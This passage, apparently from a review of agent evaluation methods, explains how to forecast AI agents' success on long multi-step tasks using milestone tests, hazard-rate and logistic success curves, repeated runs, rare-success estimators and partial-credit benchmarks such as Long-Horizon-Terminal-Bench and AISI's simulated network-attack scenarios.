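Damage from a failed stage matters much more if the agent receives *partial credit*, a score for the stages it completed instead of one pass or fail for the whole task. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage on 98 milestones from seven software projects. A milestone is a group of related changes with one development goal, usually much larger than a single bug fix. In separate tests, agents started each milestone from the developers' code. In continuous tests, they kept working on their own code and received new milestones as they finished the ones before them.

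Agents generally scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score when they worked through the milestones continuously was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest fall was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The 80% scores include partial credit, so multiplying them would not predict success on a whole sequence. Deng and colleagues score each milestone by the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, and precision is the number of tests it fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks. An agent with 90% recall and 30% precision would score 45% without completing the milestone. In continuous tests, no agent fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones on average.

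An early mistake can cause test failures at dozens of later milestones, lowering the score each time, whereas a test of the whole sequence would count it as a single failure. The gap between 80% and 38% therefore isn't a horizon residual. As agents worked through the milestones, recall kept growing almost steadily while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features but kept breaking old ones.

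Earlier work also helped the agents learn the code, so in the middle of a sequence they typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they attempted the same milestones separately.

### Old conversation or damaged code?

In a third condition of ChainSWE, agents kept both their code and their conversation from one bug to the next. Average accuracy was 36.9%, almost the same as the 36.5% when they kept the code but started a fresh conversation for each bug. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%, but the other models barely changed. On these tasks, earlier steps lowered accuracy mostly through the code they left behind, not through the earlier conversation.

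*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the amount of text in the agent's history on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. With an ordinary history, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by 0.44 each time the number of steps doubled. The decline was almost the same, 0.40, when the history was padded with extra text, and steeper, 0.69, when the history was compressed. The paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps, not the length of the text.

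The decline in success on longer tasks could come entirely from having more chances to fail, even if later steps were no harder. If every step had the same independent chance of success, p, an agent would complete a task of n steps with probability p^n, and its log-odds of success would fall by at least 0.69 each time the number of steps doubled. The observed decline was slower than that. But the figures pool different tasks, which makes the decline look gentler and could hide some of the harm that earlier steps did to later ones.

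Resetting an agent's history is an imperfect control because it removes useful notes along with mistakes. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning lowered its score from 0.872 to 0.675. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting its later reasoning made no difference. A reset might therefore lower the success rate even if the history was also distracting the agent.

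*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that resets during long data analyses helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. Resets could plausibly have this effect by removing bad work in the first case and good work in the second. However, the study sorted tasks by accuracy on the same turns that it then used for the comparison. Unusually low or high scores tend to move toward the average on a second attempt, so this pattern would tend to appear even if resets had no effect.

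### Problems with the method

An agent may solve a stage correctly in a way that doesn't fit the next checkpoint. In a ChainSWE chain from the medical imaging library MONAI, the developers fixed an early bug by changing five files, but the agent edited only the two mentioned in the bug report. For a later bug, the agent edited the right file correctly, but a test failed because it relied on the developers' other changes from the earlier fix. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests check for things an agent could not have inferred from the earlier reports. Testing the later stage from the developers' code would measure the success rate in a situation this agent never reached.

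Checkpoints can also reveal information. If a task is to find and repair a bug, a checkpoint for the repair stage reveals where the bug is. Agents may also get more total time if each stage has its own limit. Both would raise the expected success rate and produce a positive residual even if earlier work did no harm.

Recovery has the opposite effect. In the example of four repairs, suppose a final test reveals any failed repairs and the agent fixes half of them. Each repair ends up correct 90% of the time, so the agent completes the whole task 66% of the time instead of the expected 41%. The residual is about −0.5. If earlier mistakes also made later repairs harder, the two effects could cancel, leaving a residual near zero even though both were present. For tasks like this, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how runs move between states.

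A large residual also does not show what caused it. The same value of 1.4 could come from broken code, a distracting conversation or an agent that lost track of its goal. Peng and colleagues mention a benchmark of very long software projects in which none of the 71 runs whose history was shortened partway through succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. Shortening the history may have hurt those runs, or they may have grown long because they were already going wrong. To find out, someone would have to change only the history.

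Peng and colleagues found no study that had used their full procedure. They also warn about faulty grading. One review disagreed with tests taken from projects' own code changes 32.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for tests written by hand for the benchmark. Errors on that scale could easily obscure a residual as small as ChainSWE's.

### What short tests can predict

Separate tests of each stage seem to predict reasonably well whether an agent will complete a task of about three stages, provided the tests cover the hard stages and nothing in the task lets the agent recover from a failure. They are a poor guide to how much of the task the agent will complete, because they don't measure what happens after a failure.

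Suppose an agent passes the first stage of a three-stage feature 62.7% of the time, the average for the ten agents in FeatureArc. A forecaster who used that rate for every stage would expect the agent to pass 63% of stages and complete all three 25% of the time. With FeatureArc's rates for later stages, 70.2% after a pass and 22.6% after a failure, the forecast becomes 54% of stages and 31% of whole features. The simple forecast is therefore too high for partial credit and too low for complete success.

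A better set of short tests would therefore start some attempts from the agent's own failed work. The low success rate after a failure could come from broken code or from hard features. The cause doesn't matter for a forecast under the same conditions, but it matters a lot if someone plans to check the work between stages, because repairing broken code would help with the next stage but would not make a hard feature easier.

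## Extrapolating from shorter tasks to longer ones

Stage tests only work if someone has already divided the long task into parts. A forecaster who wants to know whether an agent could do a week's work usually has only the agent's results on other, shorter tasks. Forecasters typically fit a curve of success rate against task length to those results and extend it beyond the longest task. METR's collection has no task longer than 30 hours, so a forecast for a week's work depends heavily on the forecaster's choice of formula for the curve.

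### A constant hazard rate

The simplest formula comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It borrows an idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Ord measured time in minutes of human work, however fast the agent actually goes, and assumed that the hazard rate never changes. The probability of success on a task of human time t is then

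S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, with h as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

This is the formula p^n with minutes in place of steps. Using minutes avoids having to decide what counts as a step. The forecast is the same whether an hour of work is treated as one part or as six ten-minute parts.

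Because the formula has only one unknown, a single measured horizon is enough to predict the success rate at any task length and the horizon at any level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents, judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, and called for a formal comparison.

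The formula fit people's results less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

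### Hazard rates that seem to fall

Hamilton (2026) ran a more formal analysis using the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change. In terms of the 50% horizon h, the Weibull curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

where κ is called the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, it falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour of work is less likely to fail in the second.

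Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model. The shapes were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models at the time, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their shapes did not differ noticeably from those of weaker models. Hamilton took the results to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep failing at a higher background rate.

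Ord accepted the result within two weeks, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he abandoned the view that agents fail at a constant rate. He was persuaded by the estimates of the new formula's extra parameter, which were significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler version.

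However, the Weibull curve did not clearly outperform the logistic curve that METR uses. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic. METR (2026) compared the curves by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent, which suggests there is too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each agent.

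The logistic curve also has a plausible explanation. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* assumes that a longer task is more likely to contain one particularly hard part, and that the whole task is as hard as its hardest part. Suppose a task gets n random numbers, with n proportional to its length, and an agent gets m, with m depending on its ability. The agent succeeds if it has the largest number. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of success is m/(m + n), which is the logistic curve with b = 1.

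In METR's early data, the fitted values of b ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 AI models, and the value for people was 0.56. Most were a little below 1, which would be expected if the recorded human times were noisy measures of task difficulty. The model leaves out failures on easier parts of a task, just as Ord's leaves out recovery from mistakes. Ord replied that he saw the constant hazard rate as a first approximation, and that a better model might give each part of a task its own probability of success.

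### Three forecasts from one horizon

The choice of curve makes a large difference to predicted success rates away from the 50% horizon. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, using a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a logistic steepness of 0.8, which are both plausible for METR's data.

| Human time | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 0.8 |
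|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 160 hours | almost 0% | 0.2% | 5% |

A 16-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the constant hazard rate gives a success rate of 2^(−4), or 6%. The Weibull curve gives 2^(−2.3), or 20%, because 4^0.6 is about 2.3. The logistic curve gives 1/(1 + 4^0.8), or 25%. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate would expect a quarter to a third as many successes as one who uses either of the other curves.

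The Weibull and logistic forecasts differ by only five percentage points for 16-hour tasks, but for a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks, the logistic forecast is almost 30 times as high. Results on 16-hour tasks would have to be very precise to show which forecast is better. Telling a true success rate of 20% from one of 25% would take roughly 500 independent tasks of that length, and METR's whole collection has 228 tasks, most of them much shorter.

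High reliability is just as hard to forecast. With the same four-hour horizon, the agent's 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes with a constant hazard rate, 46 seconds on the logistic curve and 12 seconds on the Weibull curve. The gap between the last two is about fourfold here, but would be almost twelvefold with b = 1. Ord gives a twentyfold gap for the fits to METR's data and concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons of current agents with any confidence. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

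Failures on very short tasks can also distort the forecast for long ones. METR refitted its logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls more slowly at the long end, where there are few results to correct the fit.

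Testing the curves on held-out data hasn't shown whether they extrapolate to longer tasks. Both METR and Nguyen and Fithian held out families of tasks, so the data used to fit the curves usually included other tasks of similar length. A better test would fit the curve to tasks of up to two hours, say, and score it on tasks of eight hours or more. Even a good score would only show that the curve works over that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate in tasks longer than those already tested.

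Longer tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months require collaboration. An agent's results on solitary programming tasks don't show how well it would handle a colleague changing the requirements weeks into a project.

In some fields, the time a task takes a human may not predict AI success well, even for short tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, each doubling of human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The typical factor on METR's own tasks is about 1.8.

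### Easy and hard tasks on the same curve

All these curves compare different tasks. No one recorded an agent's chance of failing in each hour of an eight-hour task. Success may therefore fall slowly between one-hour and eight-hour tasks because some of the eight-hour tasks are easy for their length, rather than because agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

Suppose that at every length, half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that each kind has a constant hazard rate. The agent has a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. Its average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Calculated from these averages alone, the agent's chance of failing is 27% in the first hour, but only about 4% in each hour between the eighth and the sixteenth. The chance falls even though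 both hazard rates are constant, because almost all the eight-hour tasks that the agent completes are easy ones. The average at long lengths therefore reflects mainly the lower hazard rate.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original argument, and Zhao worked out which curves it could explain. Any logistic curve with b of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. When Zhao simulated such a mixture and fitted a single Weibull curve, the shape parameter was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models, even though no task in the simulation had a falling hazard rate.

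The same curves could even come from tasks whose hazard rates rise as the agent works, if the tasks differ enough from one another. A Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 therefore rules out only hazard rates that fall faster within a task than this shape implies. Similarly, the shape of 0.37 for people could reflect better error correction, or greater differences between tasks and between the people who attempted them.

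This matters when forecasting the success rate on a different mixture of tasks. It doesn't affect a forecast of the average for the same mixture, because the curve describes that average whatever produced it. In the example, the average success rate at eight hours is 36%, but a company with only the hard kind of task would see 0.4%. If every task had the same falling hazard rate instead, the company could expect 36%.

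Whether failures come from hard tasks or bad luck also affects what someone should do after a failed run. In the example, a failure on an eight-hour task suggests that the task is hard and that a second attempt will probably fail too. If all tasks were equally hard and failures were due to luck, a second attempt would have the same 36% chance of success as the first.

### What repeated runs add

Running the agent more than once on each task can help separate these explanations. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs on two-hour tasks. The first always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest, while the second has a 50% chance on every task. Their results look alike after one run of each task, but with two runs, the first agent succeeds both times on 50% of the tasks and the second on only 25%.

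METR's agents are closer to the first kind. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated runs by agent and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, that would have happened in about 60% of the groups.

Zhao found a way to use this agreement to test how the hazard rate changes within a task. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once, because both require two hours of work without a failure. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds on average across them. In the example above, the agent completes a one-hour task in both of two runs 58% of the time, which is also its success rate on a single run of a two-hour task.

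If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so it is more likely to complete one two-hour task than two separate one-hour tasks. The task length at which its success rate equals its chance of completing both one-hour tasks will then be more than two hours. If the hazard rate rises, that length will be less than two hours. A forecaster can therefore tell whether the hazard rate falls or rises by checking whether the ratio of that length to one hour is above or below 2.

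In Zhao's notation, this ratio is 2^(1/k), where k is the Weibull shape parameter within a single task, not the shape parameter κ of the average curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls over time and the ratio is above 2.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard rate. Zhao therefore found no evidence for a falling rate, which is weaker than finding evidence against one.

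For leading models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in these data, many of the results point in the opposite direction. In the newer release, GPT-5's ratio was 1.38 (interval 1.20 to 1.69), meaning that two runs on one-hour tasks both succeeded about as often as one run on an 83-minute task. The whole interval was below 2 for nine of the ten leading models in that release. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, with a ratio of 1.67 (interval 1.43 to 2.10). In the older release, the whole interval was below 2 for all five leading models.

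However, the finding depends partly on how METR obtained the human times. It timed people on most tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times, none of the ten leading models in the newer release had an interval entirely below 2, though three of the five in the older release still did. The finding also disappeared in the newer release when Zhao kept only the tasks with estimated times, but only six leading models had enough data.

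Using only some of the tasks widens the intervals because the samples are smaller, but it also moved the estimates closer to 2. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse in the newer release, the median ratio was 1.58 with all tasks, 1.72 with only the tasks whose human times were measured, and 1.97 with only those whose times were estimated. Errors in the human times or differences between the two sets of tasks might explain this, but Zhao has not established which.

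The test relies on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent of each other, apart from how hard the task is. Runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server, which would make them agree more often and create a false sign of a rising hazard rate.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks, relative to their human time, is the same at every length.
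- The average success curve is logistic.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to run again, and which runs to exclude, had nothing to do with how hard the tasks were for their length.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task.

Zhao addressed shared faults by comparing only runs from different batches, meaning runs that started at clearly separate times. All five leading models in the older release still had intervals below 2. Only five leading models in the newer release had enough such runs, and three of them had intervals below 2. Zhao also tested for extra agreement within batches and found no clear sign of it, but the test detected a true correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations.

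The choice of which tasks to rerun could affect the result a lot. In one artificial example with a constant hazard rate, the correct ratio was 2, but uneven selection of tasks raised the result to 3.3. That kind of selection would hide a rising hazard rate, while other kinds might exaggerate one.

The assumption about the mixture is also doubtful. If eight-hour tasks are harder for their length than one-hour tasks, because they are more likely to contain a design problem that the agent can't solve, the success rate will fall quickly with length even if the agent is no more likely to fail late in a task than early in it. Zhao acknowledges that this could explain a ratio below 2, instead of a hazard rate that rises within each task, and the data fit both explanations.

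This is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and it does not correct its intervals for the large number of comparisons. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The objection to reading a falling hazard rate from the average curve is well supported, because it follows from well-known results in survival analysis and anyone can check it with a small example. The claim that hazard rates rise for some leading models is much less certain.

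### Forecasting several successes in a row

Repeated runs are also useful to someone who needs an agent to succeed every time. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) used METR's data to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. On average across models, this length was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 in the older release and 2.39 in the newer one. The factor would have been 1 if the agents had always completed some tasks and never completed the others, and 4 if the hazard rate had been constant on every task.

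For an agent with a four-hour horizon, a factor of about 2.35 means that it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes. A forecaster who used only the average curve and treated the four runs as independent would instead predict about 30 minutes. Four independent runs all succeed half the time if each has an 84% chance of success, and the logistic curve with b = 0.8 reaches 84% at about that length. The agent does much better than this forecast because it tends to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks.

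This also makes the term "80% horizon" ambiguous. It could mean the task length at which the average success rate over all tasks is 80%, or the length at which the agent completes a typical task in 80% of runs. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found that accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length separates the two measures and changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The average would suit someone with a varied stream of tasks, but someone choosing an agent for one recurring task would learn more by running it on that task 20 times than from either horizon.

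Mahendrakar (2026), in *Three Hazards Under One Horizon*, argues that every forecast of high reliability depends on which account of failure is right, while the trend in the 50% horizon barely depends on it. Zhao reports that Mahendrakar recommends publishing the distribution of success rates across tasks, based on repeated attempts, alongside the average curve.

### An experiment that could decide

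To find out how the hazard rate changes within a task, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests running the agent repeatedly on each of several nested versions of one task. For example, an eight-hour programming project could have versions that end after the first one, two and four hours of human work, each with its own check that everything so far is correct. The agent would start every run from the beginning.

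Suppose an agent completes the one-hour version of a task 80% of the time. A constant hazard rate predicts that it will complete the two-hour version 64% of the time and the four-hour version 41% of the time. Higher success rates would mean the hazard falls over the course of the task, and lower rates would mean it rises. Because every version belongs to the same task, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could not produce the result. Telling a true success rate of 41% from one of 50% would take about 240 runs of the four-hour version. Researchers could spread these runs over several projects, as long as they compared each project's four-hour version with its own shorter versions.

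The hazard rate could rise because the hardest part of a project comes at the end, even if the agent's earlier work did no harm. To separate these explanations, researchers could change the order of the parts where the project allows it. They could also insert errors, as Zhao also suggests, and see whether the agent repairs them or makes more mistakes afterwards.

The closest existing experiment is the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues. The hazard rate clearly rose for models that did not reason before answering, but for models that did reason, earlier errors did not make later errors more likely. The hazard rate may therefore rise for some agents and not others, even on the same task.

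Results from real software are harder to interpret. In FeatureArc, agents failed less often on stages that followed a success than on first stages. The hazard rate could be falling because agents get to know the code as they work. The result could equally come from a mixture of easier and harder features, since a feature whose first stage the agent passed is probably one of the easier ones. Running every feature many times and comparing later stages with earlier ones within the same feature would help distinguish these explanations.

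## Tasks an agent almost never completes

Forecasters can fit a success curve only if the agent sometimes succeeds. On the hardest tasks it may fail every run, and pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that missed one final check and to an agent that got nowhere. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that for dangerous tasks, even a low chance of success may be unacceptable. Forecasters would therefore like to detect a rising chance of success before the agent first succeeds.

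### What a row of failures shows

Suppose a new model raises an agent's chance of completing a task from 0.01% to 1%. This is a hundredfold gain, but 20 runs will probably not reveal it. At a 1% success rate, there is still an 82% chance that all 20 runs fail (0.99^20), compared with 99.8% at the old rate.

An agent can fail every run in a small sample even if its successes aren't rare. With a 14% success rate, it would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so zero successes in 20 runs rule out only rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. With METR's six runs per task, that limit rises to 39%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a researcher needs about 300 runs if the true rate is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

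The formula p^n shows why an agent's first successes can seem sudden. On a task of 100 independent steps, an agent with 91.2% accuracy per step succeeds 0.01% of the time. Raising step accuracy to 95.5% raises the success rate to 1%, but twenty runs at either level would probably produce no successes. Another 3.8 points of step accuracy would then raise the success rate to 50%.

### Smoother scores or more samples

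Researchers had met the same problem with language models that answer questions. Some abilities, called emergent abilities, seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number, and its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 75% to 95%. If only a perfect answer counts, its score goes from 0.1% to 6% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with smoother metrics and found mostly gradual improvement. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they allowed that some jumps could be real.

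A smoother metric does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared three metrics, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, on two multiple-choice tests. All three began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed tests too small to detect low success rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, addressed this problem with PassUntil, a method that draws answers from a model until r of them pass. It estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at a large number such as 100,000. With r = 1, the estimate is noisy and too high on average (about 4.7% for a question with a true rate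 of 1%), but the method can detect successes that an ordinary test would miss.

They trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models, which rose steadily with size. Their formula for the success rate of a model with N parameters is

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. It comes from multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a correct answer, much as p^n multiplies steps, and assuming that the loss on each token falls as a power of N. Plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N then gives a straight line. From the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted the largest model's score on a code-writing test to within 0.05%. On some other tasks, success rose faster than the formula allows, so measuring tiny rates accurately did not always make them easy to extrapolate.

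Hu and colleagues preferred taking more samples to using a smoother metric, because a smoother metric is little help in predicting when a model will start to pass the test people care about. Giving agents partial credit also changes the metric, so the same objection applies.

### What massive sampling would cost

Generating 100,000 short answers is affordable, but an agent may work for hours on each run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average run of 88.9 minutes at an estimated cost of $10.79. At that price, if an agent succeeds 1% of the time, the 300 runs needed for a good chance of seeing at least one success would cost about $3,200 for a single task. Running the task 100,000 times would cost over $1 million.

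The strongest models can be far more expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026), the benchmark's October 2026 successor, estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task with a three-hour limit. Three hundred runs of one task would cost about $119,000, although this estimate ignores discounts for text that the model has already processed.

Engineers who study rare failures have methods that reduce the number of samples they need. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies one of these to language models, devoting more of the samples to partly written answers that look likely to lead to the rare result. The method works on answers to a fixed prompt. Højmark and colleagues had suggested adapting it to agents, but researchers would have to recognise promising runs and copy the whole environment partway through, including files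 and running programs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such work on language models as "still in its infancy".

### Two cheaper estimators

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two other methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which Højmark and colleagues later tested. The *milestone method* measures the agent's success rate separately at each stage, or milestone, and multiplies the rates together. Peng and colleagues do the same multiplication to get the expected success rate for the horizon residual. The method assumes the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in a fixed order.

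Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task 0.01% of the time. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the product of the four measured pass rates will typically be off by about 60% of the true completion rate. A researcher would need nearly 28,000 full runs to get an equally precise estimate.

The second method, *expert best-of-N*, is for tasks on which the agent cannot pass even the separate milestones. At each step the model writes N actions, and a program ranks them from most to least probable under the model. A human expert picks the first action on the list that seems to make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the agent's estimated chance of completing the task without help is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. If the expert picks the first action at one step and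 the third at the next, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12, or about 4%.

Højmark and colleagues compared both estimates with 100 full runs on each of ten short tasks, using agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They graded the full runs both by the final answer alone and by whether every milestone answer was also correct and in order. Five of the ten tasks show the pattern.

| Task | Final answer correct | Every milestone correct | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
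|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon calculation | 25% | 20% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Freon volumes | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The measured rate was inside the milestone method's interval on nine of the ten tasks when every milestone had to be correct, but above it on seven when only the final answer counted. Agents often reached the right answer without giving each intermediate answer correctly and in order, and the method does not count those successes. Two of the seven misses were under two percentage points, which could be chance with 100 runs, but the misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon task were over 30 points.

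The expert method underestimated the measured success rate on all ten tasks because it multiplies by at most one half at every step, however easy the step is. On the doubling task, the agent submits 1 and keeps doubling it over eight milestones. If the expert always picks the first action, the estimate is (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, but the agent succeeds 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues add that no other conversion from bits to probability would fix this, because a researcher could add trivial steps to an easy task until it needed as many bits as a hard one, while hardly changing its success rate.

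There is therefore good evidence that both methods underestimate success on these tasks, but success was rare on only one of them. On the program-editing task, the milestone estimate was 30 times lower than the measured rate, which was based on just three successes. The size of the error on a long task with a true success rate of one in ten thousand is uncertain.

### No success at any milestone

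An agent might also fail every attempt at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how high its chance of completing the task could still be. If the agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, then under their assumptions its chance of passing all four in a row is at most about 0.006%, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failed runs of the whole task would only limit that chance to 8.8%.

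This limit applies to a single pass through the task. An agent that can retry has a better chance, depending on how much progress it loses when it fails. Count every try at a milestone as one attempt. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record in this example implies that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, that figure drops to 10. A coding agent that saves its work is probably closer to the second case.

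Both limits assume that the agent can reach the goal only by passing the milestones, and that it is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test. The agents that Højmark and colleagues studied often found another route. Zero successes at every milestone is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent will almost never complete a task when the milestones are necessary.

### Partial credit on long tasks

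Many current benchmarks measure progress directly by giving partial credit at the end of a full run. The first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment, repairing a data pipeline or playing a long game. A script scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and the reward for the run is the weighted average of these scores. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if the reward is at least 0.95 and as perfectly solved if it is 1.

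Li and colleagues tested 17 models with one run per task. Ten of the models solved no task perfectly, so they would have tied for last if only perfect solutions counted. Of the 782 runs, 50 scored at least 0.95 and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress that pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden, and 90 of them scored between 0.75 and 0.95. The researchers expect these near-misses to be an early sign that models are improving.

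Models with higher average rewards tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.74), but part of this correlation is automatic because each solved task adds at least 0.95 to a model's total reward. Grok 4.5 solved 13 tasks and had an average reward of 0.51, while GLM 5.2 solved one and averaged 0.32. These figures imply that Grok averaged about 0.33 on the tasks it failed and GLM about 0.30. The tasks Grok failed were probably harder, but it would have been hard to tell from partial credit on failures alone which model had solved 13 tasks.

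The second version extends the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours and has 77 tasks. In 30 of the new ones, the agent has to write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering tool, given only examples of its output. The average score on these tasks was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit.

Li and colleagues also recorded the reward every 30 minutes. Of 693 runs with a score at 30 minutes, 267 later gained more than 0.05, but only 60 later reached the threshold of 0.95. For every model, the average reward on unsolved tasks was higher after three hours than after one. An agent whose score is rising partway through a run is therefore still doing useful work, but most such runs do not complete the task.

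### Counting steps on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives partial credit more simply, by counting the steps an agent completes in a simulated attack on a computer network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, in two simulations: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. No model completed either attack, but with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

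Agents also completed more steps when they had a larger token budget. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off, and rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A forecaster can only compare two step counts if the agents had the same budget.

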